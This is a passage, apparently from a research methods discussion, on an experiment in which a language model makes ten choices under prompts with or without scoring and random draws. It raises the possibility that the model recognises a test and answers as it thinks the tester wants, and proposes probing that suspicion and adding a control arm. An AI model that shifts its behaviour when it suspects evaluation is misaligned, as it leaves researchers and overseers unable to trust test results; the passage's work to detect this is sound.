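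Finally, ten odd choices in a row look like a test, and a model may answer the way it thinks the tester wants. If this happens equally in every arm, it won't create a difference between them. But a prompt that mentions scoring and random draws looks more like an experiment than one that doesn't, so a difference between the random-draw and no-scoring arms could come from the model's suspicion. The researcher can ask the model in copies of the sessions whether it suspects a test, then compare its answers across arms. She can also add a control in which the prompt says that the program will draw one choice at random and record its number, with no other effect.
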